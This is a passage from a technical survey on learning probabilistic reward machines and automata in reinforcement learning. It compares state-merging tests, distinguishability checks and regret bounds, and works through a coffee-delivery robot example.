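| T-maze | 29 states, 0.0 | 104 states, 4.0 | 18 states, 4.0 |
| Cookie | 220 states, 1.0 | 116 states, 1.0 | 91 states, 1.0 |
| Cheese maze | 669 states, 0.69 | 1,158 states, 0.40 | 326 states, 0.81 |
| Mini-hall | 897 states, 0.33 | out of time | 5,134 states, 0.91 |

Ronca and De Giacomo's corridor task, which has enemies, is the closest of these to the coffee task, because its rewards are random and their probabilities depend on the past. All three methods found the same 11 states there.

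In the T-maze, FlexFringe learned more states than the simple-language version but missed the one distinction that mattered, so its policy earned no reward. An automaton can have unnecessary states and also merge states that should be separate, so the total number of states doesn't show whether it is correct. The versions with 104 and 18 states earned the same reward, but they can't both be the minimal RDP guaranteed by the theorems. Either the larger automaton has unnecessary states, or the smaller one merged states that a good policy doesn't need to separate. Deb and colleagues don't report the true sizes, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

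In Mini-hall, the larger automaton gave the better policy. The environment has 12 hidden positions and only 6 observations, and the agent does not see where it starts. The simple-language version needed 5,134 states to earn a reward of 0.91. Some of these are copies of the same state for different steps of the 15-step episodes. In the Cheese maze, FlexFringe did better than AdaCT-H on longer episodes because it can reuse a state at several steps.

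The simple languages also made learning much faster. Learning with them took 2.2 seconds in the Cheese maze, compared with 207 seconds for the Count-Min-Sketch, and 24 seconds in Mini-hall, where the sketch exceeded its 1,800-second limit.

### When no amount of data is enough

All of these guarantees assume that μ₀ is above zero for the policy that produced the data. If it is zero, two different states give exactly the same data under that policy. Murjani and Patel's algorithm, PEC, checks for a closely related problem. Given two complete candidate RDPs with exact probabilities and the set of actions the policy can take, it decides whether any amount of data from that policy could favour one candidate over the other.

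Suppose one candidate has separate states for A's and B's coffee, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.7, and the other has a single "holding coffee" state with a rate of 0.8. PEC explores every pair of states the two automata can reach together. Fetching coffee from A leads from the start state to the pair (holding A, holding coffee), where PEC compares the two probability tables for each action the policy can take. If the policy sometimes delivers, the tables differ (0.9 against 0.8), and PEC returns "deliver A's coffee" as the experiment that separates the candidates. If the robot collects coffee from both machines but never enters the office, the tables match at every pair, and PEC reports that the candidates are equivalent under this policy.

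Murjani and Patel prove that in that case the odds between the candidates stay at their initial values, however many episodes follow. The robot in this example visits every state, but to change the odds it also has to take the revealing action.

The search takes time proportional to |Q||Q′||A||O|, where Q and Q′ are the two sets of states. This time doesn't depend on the episode length, because the algorithm only has to check each pair of states once. PEC certified a case with about a million pairs in 4.65 seconds. In one test, it agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models.

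PEC doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for small gaps. It answers yes or no, so success rates of 0.9 and 0.8999 count as different, just like 0.9 and 0.1. It also needs exact probabilities, which a learner doesn't have. If the tables come from counts, two estimates of the same probability almost never agree exactly, and PEC then finds a difference nearly everywhere. Murjani and Patel's remedy is a tolerance τ. If every estimate is within an error η of the truth, and real differences are at least γ, the answers are correct when

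2η < τ < γ − 2η.

(This η is an estimation error, not the η in Ronca and De Giacomo's bound.) Such a τ exists only if η is below γ/4. The error falls with the square root of the number of visits, so a gap one tenth as large requires a hundred times as many visits.

In the test, with γ = 0.5 and 600 episodes per candidate, η was between 0.07 and 0.10. With no tolerance, PEC never certified two equivalent candidates. Every tolerance inside the window gave the right answer, and a tolerance above the window made PEC classify different candidates as equivalent. A wrong τ therefore has the same effects as a wrong noise tolerance in SRMI.

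Murjani and Patel also calculated μ₀ for four small environments and found that it was exactly zero in three. In all four, the policy never takes the action that would reveal the difference. In the maze, for example, it always waits. The assumption can therefore fail even on standard tasks, but these results don't show how often it fails for the policies people use.

Their work shows which part of the distinguishability an agent can change. Distinguishability depends on how likely the policy is to produce a future that reveals a difference, and on how large that difference is. The agent can change only the first. In a family of corridors where the difference is at the far end, μ₀ under partly random exploration falls by a factor of four with each extra room, to 1/4,096 with seven rooms. With eight rooms, a uniformly random agent performs the revealing experiment in one attempt out of 256,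 while an agent following a designed sequence of actions performs it every time. For the coffee robot, going straight from the machine to the office raises the gap from 0.0002 to 0.2, but no route raises it further.

### Events that are impossible in one state

A learner can avoid comparing frequencies if some event never happens in one of the two states. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses this idea in a method called TCIRL. The agent has to find out which hidden pattern of past events permanently changes how the environment behaves. The user supplies two markers, one for an event that can happen only before the change and one for an event that can happen only afterwards.

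In the main example, an agent moves between four gene sites, and a patient starts to recover without medicine only after the agent has visited the first site, the second, the first again and then the fourth. Until then, the patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 at each step, and afterwards they never get worse. A single worsening therefore proves that the agent had not yet completed the sequence. TCIRL turns each of these inferences into a hard constraint and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest automaton that satisfies them all, as JIRP does with rewards.

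When the probabilities are close, a learner needs much less data to tell two states apart by a marker, an event that occurs in only one of them, than by a difference in frequencies. If an event has probability 0.01 in one state and 0 in the other, the learner has a 95% chance of seeing it within 300 steps in the first state. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51, the learner needs about 20,000 observations of each state just for the gap to reach two standard errors.

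TCIRL found the correct five-state automaton in all 50 runs of the gene task. In a traffic task, every run produced a seven-state automaton that was correct for every history before the end of an episode. In both tasks, on average, the agent's final reward was within 0.1 points of what it earned when it knew the pattern from the start.

The same work also shows that if two reward machines ever give different rewards, they do so on some sequence no longer than the number of environment states multiplied by the sizes of the two machines. For an office with 108 cells and machines with two states each, this limit is 432 steps, compared with about 2 × 10³³ in JIRP's original proof.

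TCIRL assumes that rewards don't depend on history, so it doesn't learn reward machines. A reward could still serve as a marker. The robot never earns a 1 without coffee, so a single 1 proves that it had some. But A's and B's coffee can both earn either 0 or 1, so no single reward separates them, and the learner has to go back to counting. If rewards were corrupted, one false 1 would become a hard constraint that the learner never drops.

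## How many states are wrongly added or removed, and what each error costs

A learner that compares frequencies will eventually give A's and B's coffee separate states, but how soon depends on how strict its test is.

### How many deliveries reveal a gap

With N deliveries of each coffee, the threshold of ALERGIA's Hoeffding test simplifies to

√(2 ln(2/α) / N).

It falls below a gap g once

N > 2 ln(2/α) / g².

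For g = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this comes to 2 × 3.69 / 0.04, or about 185 deliveries of each coffee, as before. Dohmen and colleagues' rule, α = 1/M³, gives α = 10⁻¹² for M = 10,000 samples. The logarithm then rises from 3.69 to 28.3, and the learner needs about 1,420 deliveries of each coffee.

Even then, the learner detects the difference only about half the time, because the threshold equals the true gap of 0.2 and the observed gap varies around it. For a 95% chance of detection, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors below 0.2. With N deliveries of each coffee, the standard error is √(0.30/N), so this takes 327 deliveries of each at α = 0.05 and about 1,780 at α = 10⁻¹². With only 100 of each, the test at α = 0.05 separates the two coffees in about one sample out of ten.

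These figures assume equal samples of each coffee. With unlimited data on A's coffee, the robot would still need 47 deliveries of B's for an even chance at α = 0.05. Dohmen and colleagues' rule requires more samples of rare histories, because M counts all samples, not only the relevant ones. If deliveries of each coffee make up 1% of the samples, M is about 185,000 when the threshold reaches 0.2, so the learner needs about 1,850 deliveries of each.

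### Many comparisons in one run

A learner makes many comparisons. Suppose its table has 200 histories, five tests and four states, and one history represents each state. Checking every history against every representative on every test takes 4,000 comparisons.

Only a quarter of these comparisons can add a state wrongly. A history gets a new state if it differs from all the existing representatives, so the error requires a false difference between the history and the representative of the state where it belongs. A false difference on any of the five tests is enough, which gives 200 × 5 = 1,000 opportunities. The other 3,000 comparisons are between histories that belong in different states, where the learner makes an error if it misses the difference on all five tests.

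Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the difference between two frequencies, limits the probability of a false difference to α. The expected number of wrongly added states is therefore at most 1,000α, whether or not the comparisons are independent:

| α | Deliveries of each coffee for a 50% chance of detection | For a 95% chance | Limit on expected wrongly added states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 185 | 327 | 50 |
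| 0.00005 | 530 | 758 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,417 | 1,776 | 0.000000001 |

The middle row divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of wrongly adding any state to at most 5%. Because N depends on the logarithm of α, a test a thousand times stricter needs only 345 more deliveries of each coffee for an even chance of detection. A learner that can easily collect more data therefore loses little by being strict. But if the data are fixed at 400 deliveries of each coffee, the first test almost always separates A's coffee from B's, and the other two usually merge them.

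The limit of 50 in the first row is also very pessimistic. When the two samples are the same size, the same inequality gives α²/2 instead of α, so the limit falls to 1.25 states. The normal approximation gives about 0.12 states, even for rewards with a frequency of 0.5, which vary the most. The test at α = 0.05 is therefore much stricter than the value of α implies, and a smaller α mostly adds wrong merges.

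A learner that keeps testing with a fixed α will eventually find a false difference, because its threshold is a fixed number of standard errors (3.84 for frequencies near 0.5). Tappler and colleagues avoid this in their convergence proof by letting α shrink faster than 1/n², where n is the number of samples. For one pair of histories and two possible outputs, they show that the probability of a wrong result is at most 8nα. If α = 1/n³, this bound is 8/n², and its sum over all n is finite, so the errors eventually stop with probability one. If α = 0.05, the bound is above 1 from the third sample onwards, so it no longer limits the probability of an error.

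In their experiments, though, Tappler and colleagues found that their learner did better with a fixed α, and they used 0.05 throughout. This may be because, by the calculation above, the looser test adds few states wrongly and needs much less data to find the real ones.

### Differences that appear late

In the mining task, the robot's reward shows whether it had equipment only after it finds ore and then reaches the market. If the robot does both on only a fraction p of its visits to a history, it needs N/p visits to get N useful observations. At p = 0.1, getting the 185 deliveries takes 1,850 visits to each history.

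This applies to a learner that counts rewards separately for each continuation. If the learner instead compares the frequencies of whole futures, as AdaCT-H does, the gap also shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, and the same Hoeffding test needs about 18,400 visits. Part of the increase comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same bound for a rare event as for a coin toss, although the rare event varies less. With two such steps in a row, p is 0.01, and the test needs 18,500 visits with separate counts and 1.84 million with whole futures.

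Tappler and colleagues' learner reduces this cost by directing its experiments. It builds a tree of the sequences it has observed too rarely, then chooses inputs that follow the tree's branches until the system produces an output that isn't on the tree. This raises p when the rare step is the learner's own choice, but the learner still has to wait for a rare step that happens by chance.

Their learner also has a second rule for separating histories, which can work with much less data. If an output has occurred after one history and never after another, the learner treats the two as different, provided it has a minimum number of observations of each. But this rule can also add states wrongly. Suppose the learner has seen some failed first cups from A and ten second cups. There is a 35% chance that all ten second cups earned a reward, and if they did, the rule gives second cups their own state.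 After 44 cups, the chance is 1%. For a failure that happens once in 100 deliveries, reaching 1% takes about 460 cups. The convergence proof does not include this rule.

### Measured state counts

Tappler and colleagues report true and learned state counts for a problem closely related to learning reward machines. They learn Markov decision processes with an output on every state, in which the input and the next output determine the next state. They compared their query learner with IOAlergia, the state-merging method for systems with inputs, and gave both about the same amount of data.

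In the two gridworlds, a robot sees only the terrain under it, and its probability of slipping to a neighbouring tile depends on the terrain it is entering. The shared coin is a randomised protocol that two computer processes use to reach agreement. The slot machine has three reels, and the probability of a winning symbol falls as fewer rounds remain.

| System | Outputs observed | True states | Query learner | IOAlergia |
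|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 3.1 million | 35 | 35 | 21 |
| Second gridworld | 3.7 million | 72 | 72 | 31 |
| Shared coin | 0.5 million | 272 | 163 | 94 |
| Slot machine, shorter run | 4.8 million | 109 | 109 | 86 |
| Slot machine, longer run | 24.3 million | 109 | 109 | 97 |

IOAlergia learned too few states every time. The true state counts are those of the smallest correct models, so a model with fewer states must be wrong somewhere. In the first gridworld, the best policy reaches the goal within 11 steps with probability 0.96. The query learner's model gives 0.97, but IOAlergia's gives 0.23. In the second gridworld, the true probability of reaching the goal within 14 steps is 0.93, but IOAlergia's model gives 0.02, so a planner using it would treat the goal as almost unreachable.

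IOAlergia's test was stricter in these runs. Its error level was 10,000 divided by the total length of the traces, or about 0.003 in the first gridworld. By the formula above, it needed about 1.7 times as many visits as a test at 0.05 to detect the same gap. The traces also differed, since IOAlergia learned from random inputs. To check whether this explained the result, Tappler and colleagues gave IOAlergia the query learner's traces, but its models became less accurate overall.

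The shared coin shows the effect of rarely reached states. Finishing the protocol takes at least 14 steps, while the query learner's traces had about 5.5 outputs on average and IOAlergia's had 8. Many states never appeared in the query learner's data, so no test could have found them. In the true system, the two processes can finish with different results with probability up to 0.107, but in both learned models that probability is 0.

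A learned machine can have the right number of states and still be wrong. Tappler and colleagues' learner stops when a required share of its histories are each compatible with exactly one state. For the slot machine, it learned 109 states whether the required share was 90% or 99%. Reaching 99% took five times as much data. The distance between the learned and true models, which measures how differently they behave on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.163 to 0.049. Tappler and colleagues presume that some transitions in the 90% model led to the wrong states.

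These results probably make the problem look easier than it is for reward machines. Terrains and coin values reveal a lot about the current state, and Tappler and colleagues say the many different outputs made the shared coin's states easier to tell apart. In most reward machine tasks, nearly every step earns a reward of 0. The experiments cover only four systems, with one reported result for each setting, and they don't vary the amount of noise.

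State merging can also produce too many states. According to *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021), IOAlergia often learns a larger model when inputs and outputs don't determine the true system's next state, because it can only approximate such a system. The coffee machine with a lasting defect is one such system. On a small gridworld with α = 0.05, IOAlergia learned a ten-state model. Another method, in which the user chooses the model's size and the algorithm adjusts its probabilities, produced a model that fitted the training data better.

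### A competition that did not count states

The largest comparison of methods for learning probabilistic automata doesn't show which of them finds the right states. *PAUTOMAC* (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013) describes a 2012 competition with 48 artificial problems. The target automata had 5 to 75 states and 4 to 24 symbols. Teams received 20,000 or 100,000 strings from each and had to estimate the probabilities of up to 1,000 test strings. The organizers scored only these estimates because they wanted to admit methods that don't build an automaton.

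The score for each problem was

2^(−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)),

where P(x) is the true probability of test string x, Q(x) is the team's estimate, and lower is better. This score can hide a missing state. Suppose the strings are single deliveries, with A's and B's coffee equally common. The true machine scores 3.19, and a machine that merges the two coffees scores 3.30, only about 3% worse. The difference would be easy to overlook, even though it could change which coffee the robot fetches.

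The winning team used a sampling method, which bases its predictions on many possible models instead of one. A team using a version of ALERGIA did better on targets where each symbol determines the next state, the type most like a reward-deterministic PRM. Verwer and colleagues conclude that it seems best to learn a deterministic model when the data come from one, but they caution that the teams' methods also differed in other ways.

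Details of the merge test also matter. *FlexFringe* (2022) reran several state-merging methods on the competition's problems. Plain ALERGIA did much worse than a version that pooled counts in a new way, and that version became competitive when the program also handled rare states specially. This comparison, too, was of string probabilities.

### What a missing state costs

Suppose a round trip from the office takes 10 steps via coffee machine A and 9 via coffee machine B, and both routes end in the same corridor. A's coffee earns 0.9/10 = 0.090 per step and B's earns 0.7/9 ≈ 0.078, so the robot should use A. If its reward machine has a single "holding coffee" state with a success rate of 0.8, A appears to earn 0.080 per step and B 0.089, so the robot uses B.

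This loses about 0.012 per step, or 12,000 per million steps. More experience with B's coffee doesn't help, because it lowers the merged state's estimate from 0.8 to 0.7 for both coffees, and the shorter trip still looks better.

A missing state does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. If B's trip took 10 steps or more, the robot would have no reason to prefer B, so the merged machine would do no harm. If it took 7 steps, B would be the better choice anyway. With these success rates, the merge matters only when B's trip takes between 7.8 and 10 steps, and the loss is always below 0.02 per step.

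The robot's position can also make up for a missing state. If the two routes reached the office by different doors, an agent that learned from the rewards it received could give each door its own value. If the routes shared a corridor, the agent would learn one value there that combined both coffees. An agent that compared policies by their total reward could still find that always using A earned more.

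Suppose a robot that prefers B still tries A on one trip out of 40. At α = 0.05, it needs about 62 deliveries from A for a 50% chance of telling the coffees apart. That takes about 2,500 trips and loses about 270 in total reward. With α = 1/M³, counting each delivery as a sample, it needs about 510 deliveries from A and loses about 2,200. Setting the noise tolerance in SRMI too high, or penalizing states heavily, can make the same kind of loss permanent.

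### What an extra state costs

Extra states split the data. If four states all represent "holding A's coffee" and occur equally often, each gets a quarter of the deliveries, which doubles the standard error of its estimated success rate. Each added state also gives ordinary Q-learning 108 more situations to learn about.

The new state may also start with a bad estimate, because an unlucky series of rewards often caused the learner to create it. Suppose the learner gives second cups from A their own state after ten deliveries, seven of which earned a reward. The estimated success rate is 0.7, so A appears to earn 0.070 per step for a second cup, and the robot switches to B. On average, seven more second cups from A would correct the mistake. If the robot tries A for one second cup in 40, the correction takes about 280 second cups, and the robot loses a total reward of about 30. If it never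 tried A again, it would keep losing reward, as it would with a missing state.

In these examples, the learner loses 270 or 2,200 before it finds the missing state, and about 30 before its estimate recovers from the extra state. On these figures, a looser test is better as long as the number of extra states stays small. If the learner added four such states every 1,000 trips, it would lose more than by leaving A's and B's coffee merged. JIRP's machines can grow in this way when rewards are noisy.

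### Sharing experience between machine states

Most of what the robot learns about moving around the office has nothing to do with coffee, and an algorithm can use this to make extra machine states much cheaper. Lin and Zhang do so for a PRM that the agent already knows. A transition of the product process has probability

P(q′, o′ | q, o, a) = p(o′ | o, a) · τ(q′ | q, L(o, a, o′)),

where o is the robot's position and q is the machine's state. The agent knows τ and has to learn only p, which doesn't depend on q. It therefore keeps one count for each position, action and next position, and adds to that count whatever the machine's state is. A walk down the corridor with coffee also improves its predictions for a walk without coffee.

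To plan, the agent needs the value V of each pair of machine state and position. Lin and Zhang first average over the machine's random transitions:

W(q, o, a, o′) = Σ τ(q′ | q, L(o, a, o′)) V(q′, o′), summed over q′.

The agent can calculate this average exactly because it knows τ. Only the next position remains uncertain, so the agent needs enough data to estimate movements between positions, not between all pairs of positions and machine states. It adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, whose size depends on how much W varies over the possible next positions. The bonus also keeps the agent from giving up on an action because of a few unlucky results.

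Lin and Zhang bound the regret, which is the reward lost during learning. After T steps, the main term of their bound grows as √(HOAT), ignoring logarithms, where H is the episode length, O the number of positions and A the number of actions. The number of machine states, Q, appears only inside a logarithm. In the worst case, the regret of a standard algorithm on the product process grows at least as fast as √(HQOAT).

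The bound's main term dominates in very long runs, when T is at least H³O³A². That is about 2 × 10¹³ steps for an office with 108 positions, four actions and 100-step episodes. With the constants in the theorem, another term exceeds the largest possible total reward until about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps. Computing time still grows with Q because the agent plans for every machine state.

Bourel and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows the machine's transition probabilities, but the agent still sees the machine's current state. Their algorithm separately counts movements for each position and action, pooled over machine states, and the machine's transitions for each state and label, pooled over positions. If the robot's access card works on 30% of swipes, the robot can estimate that rate by combining its experience from every position where it produces the same label in the same machine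 state.

For one version of the algorithm, the regret bound grows as

D √((Q²E + O²A) T),

where E is the largest number of relevant labels in any machine state. D is the diameter of the product process, roughly the time needed to travel between its two most distant states. The corresponding bound for a standard algorithm grows as D·Q·O·√(AT). For the office with three relevant labels, increasing the number of machine states from 3 to 30 raises the factor that multiplies D√T from 216 to 222 in the first bound, and from 648 to 6,480 in the second. Extra states can still increase D. Bourel and colleagues also require every state of the product process to be reachable from every other. The false one-cup machine violates this if the task never resets, because after the first delivery it can't return to "no cup yet".

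### When the machine is still being learned

Neither result covers a learner that has to discover the states. Pooling data across positions requires knowing which machine state each observation belongs to. If the learner has merged the states for A's coffee and B's coffee, it also pools their deliveries. If it later splits the merged state, the old counts for that state don't apply to either new state, although the movement counts remain valid.

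Duplicate states also make rewards harder to estimate. Lin and Zhang assume that the agent knows the rewards. Bourel and colleagues make the same assumption in their main presentation but describe how to relax it. When the rewards are unknown, the learner must collect separate reward samples for each duplicate state unless it can identify the duplicates, which is the original learning problem.

Regret can also fail to reflect a missing state, because Bourel and colleagues measure it against an oracle that uses the same reward machine as the agent. An oracle using the merged coffee machine would also go to B, so the robot would have no regret even though it was losing 0.012 per step compared with always using A.

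A learner can safely keep its knowledge of the building each time it revises its machine. Lin and Zhang give an exploration method that collects movement data without looking at rewards. It tries to reach every position that isn't too hard to reach. Ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, the number of episodes it takes is proportional to O⁵A³H²G²/ε², where G is the largest expected total reward and ε is the permitted error. The agent can then use the same data to plan for any history-dependent reward function, however many machine states it needs. But the planner needs the correct reward function, and with the merged machine it would still send the robot to B.
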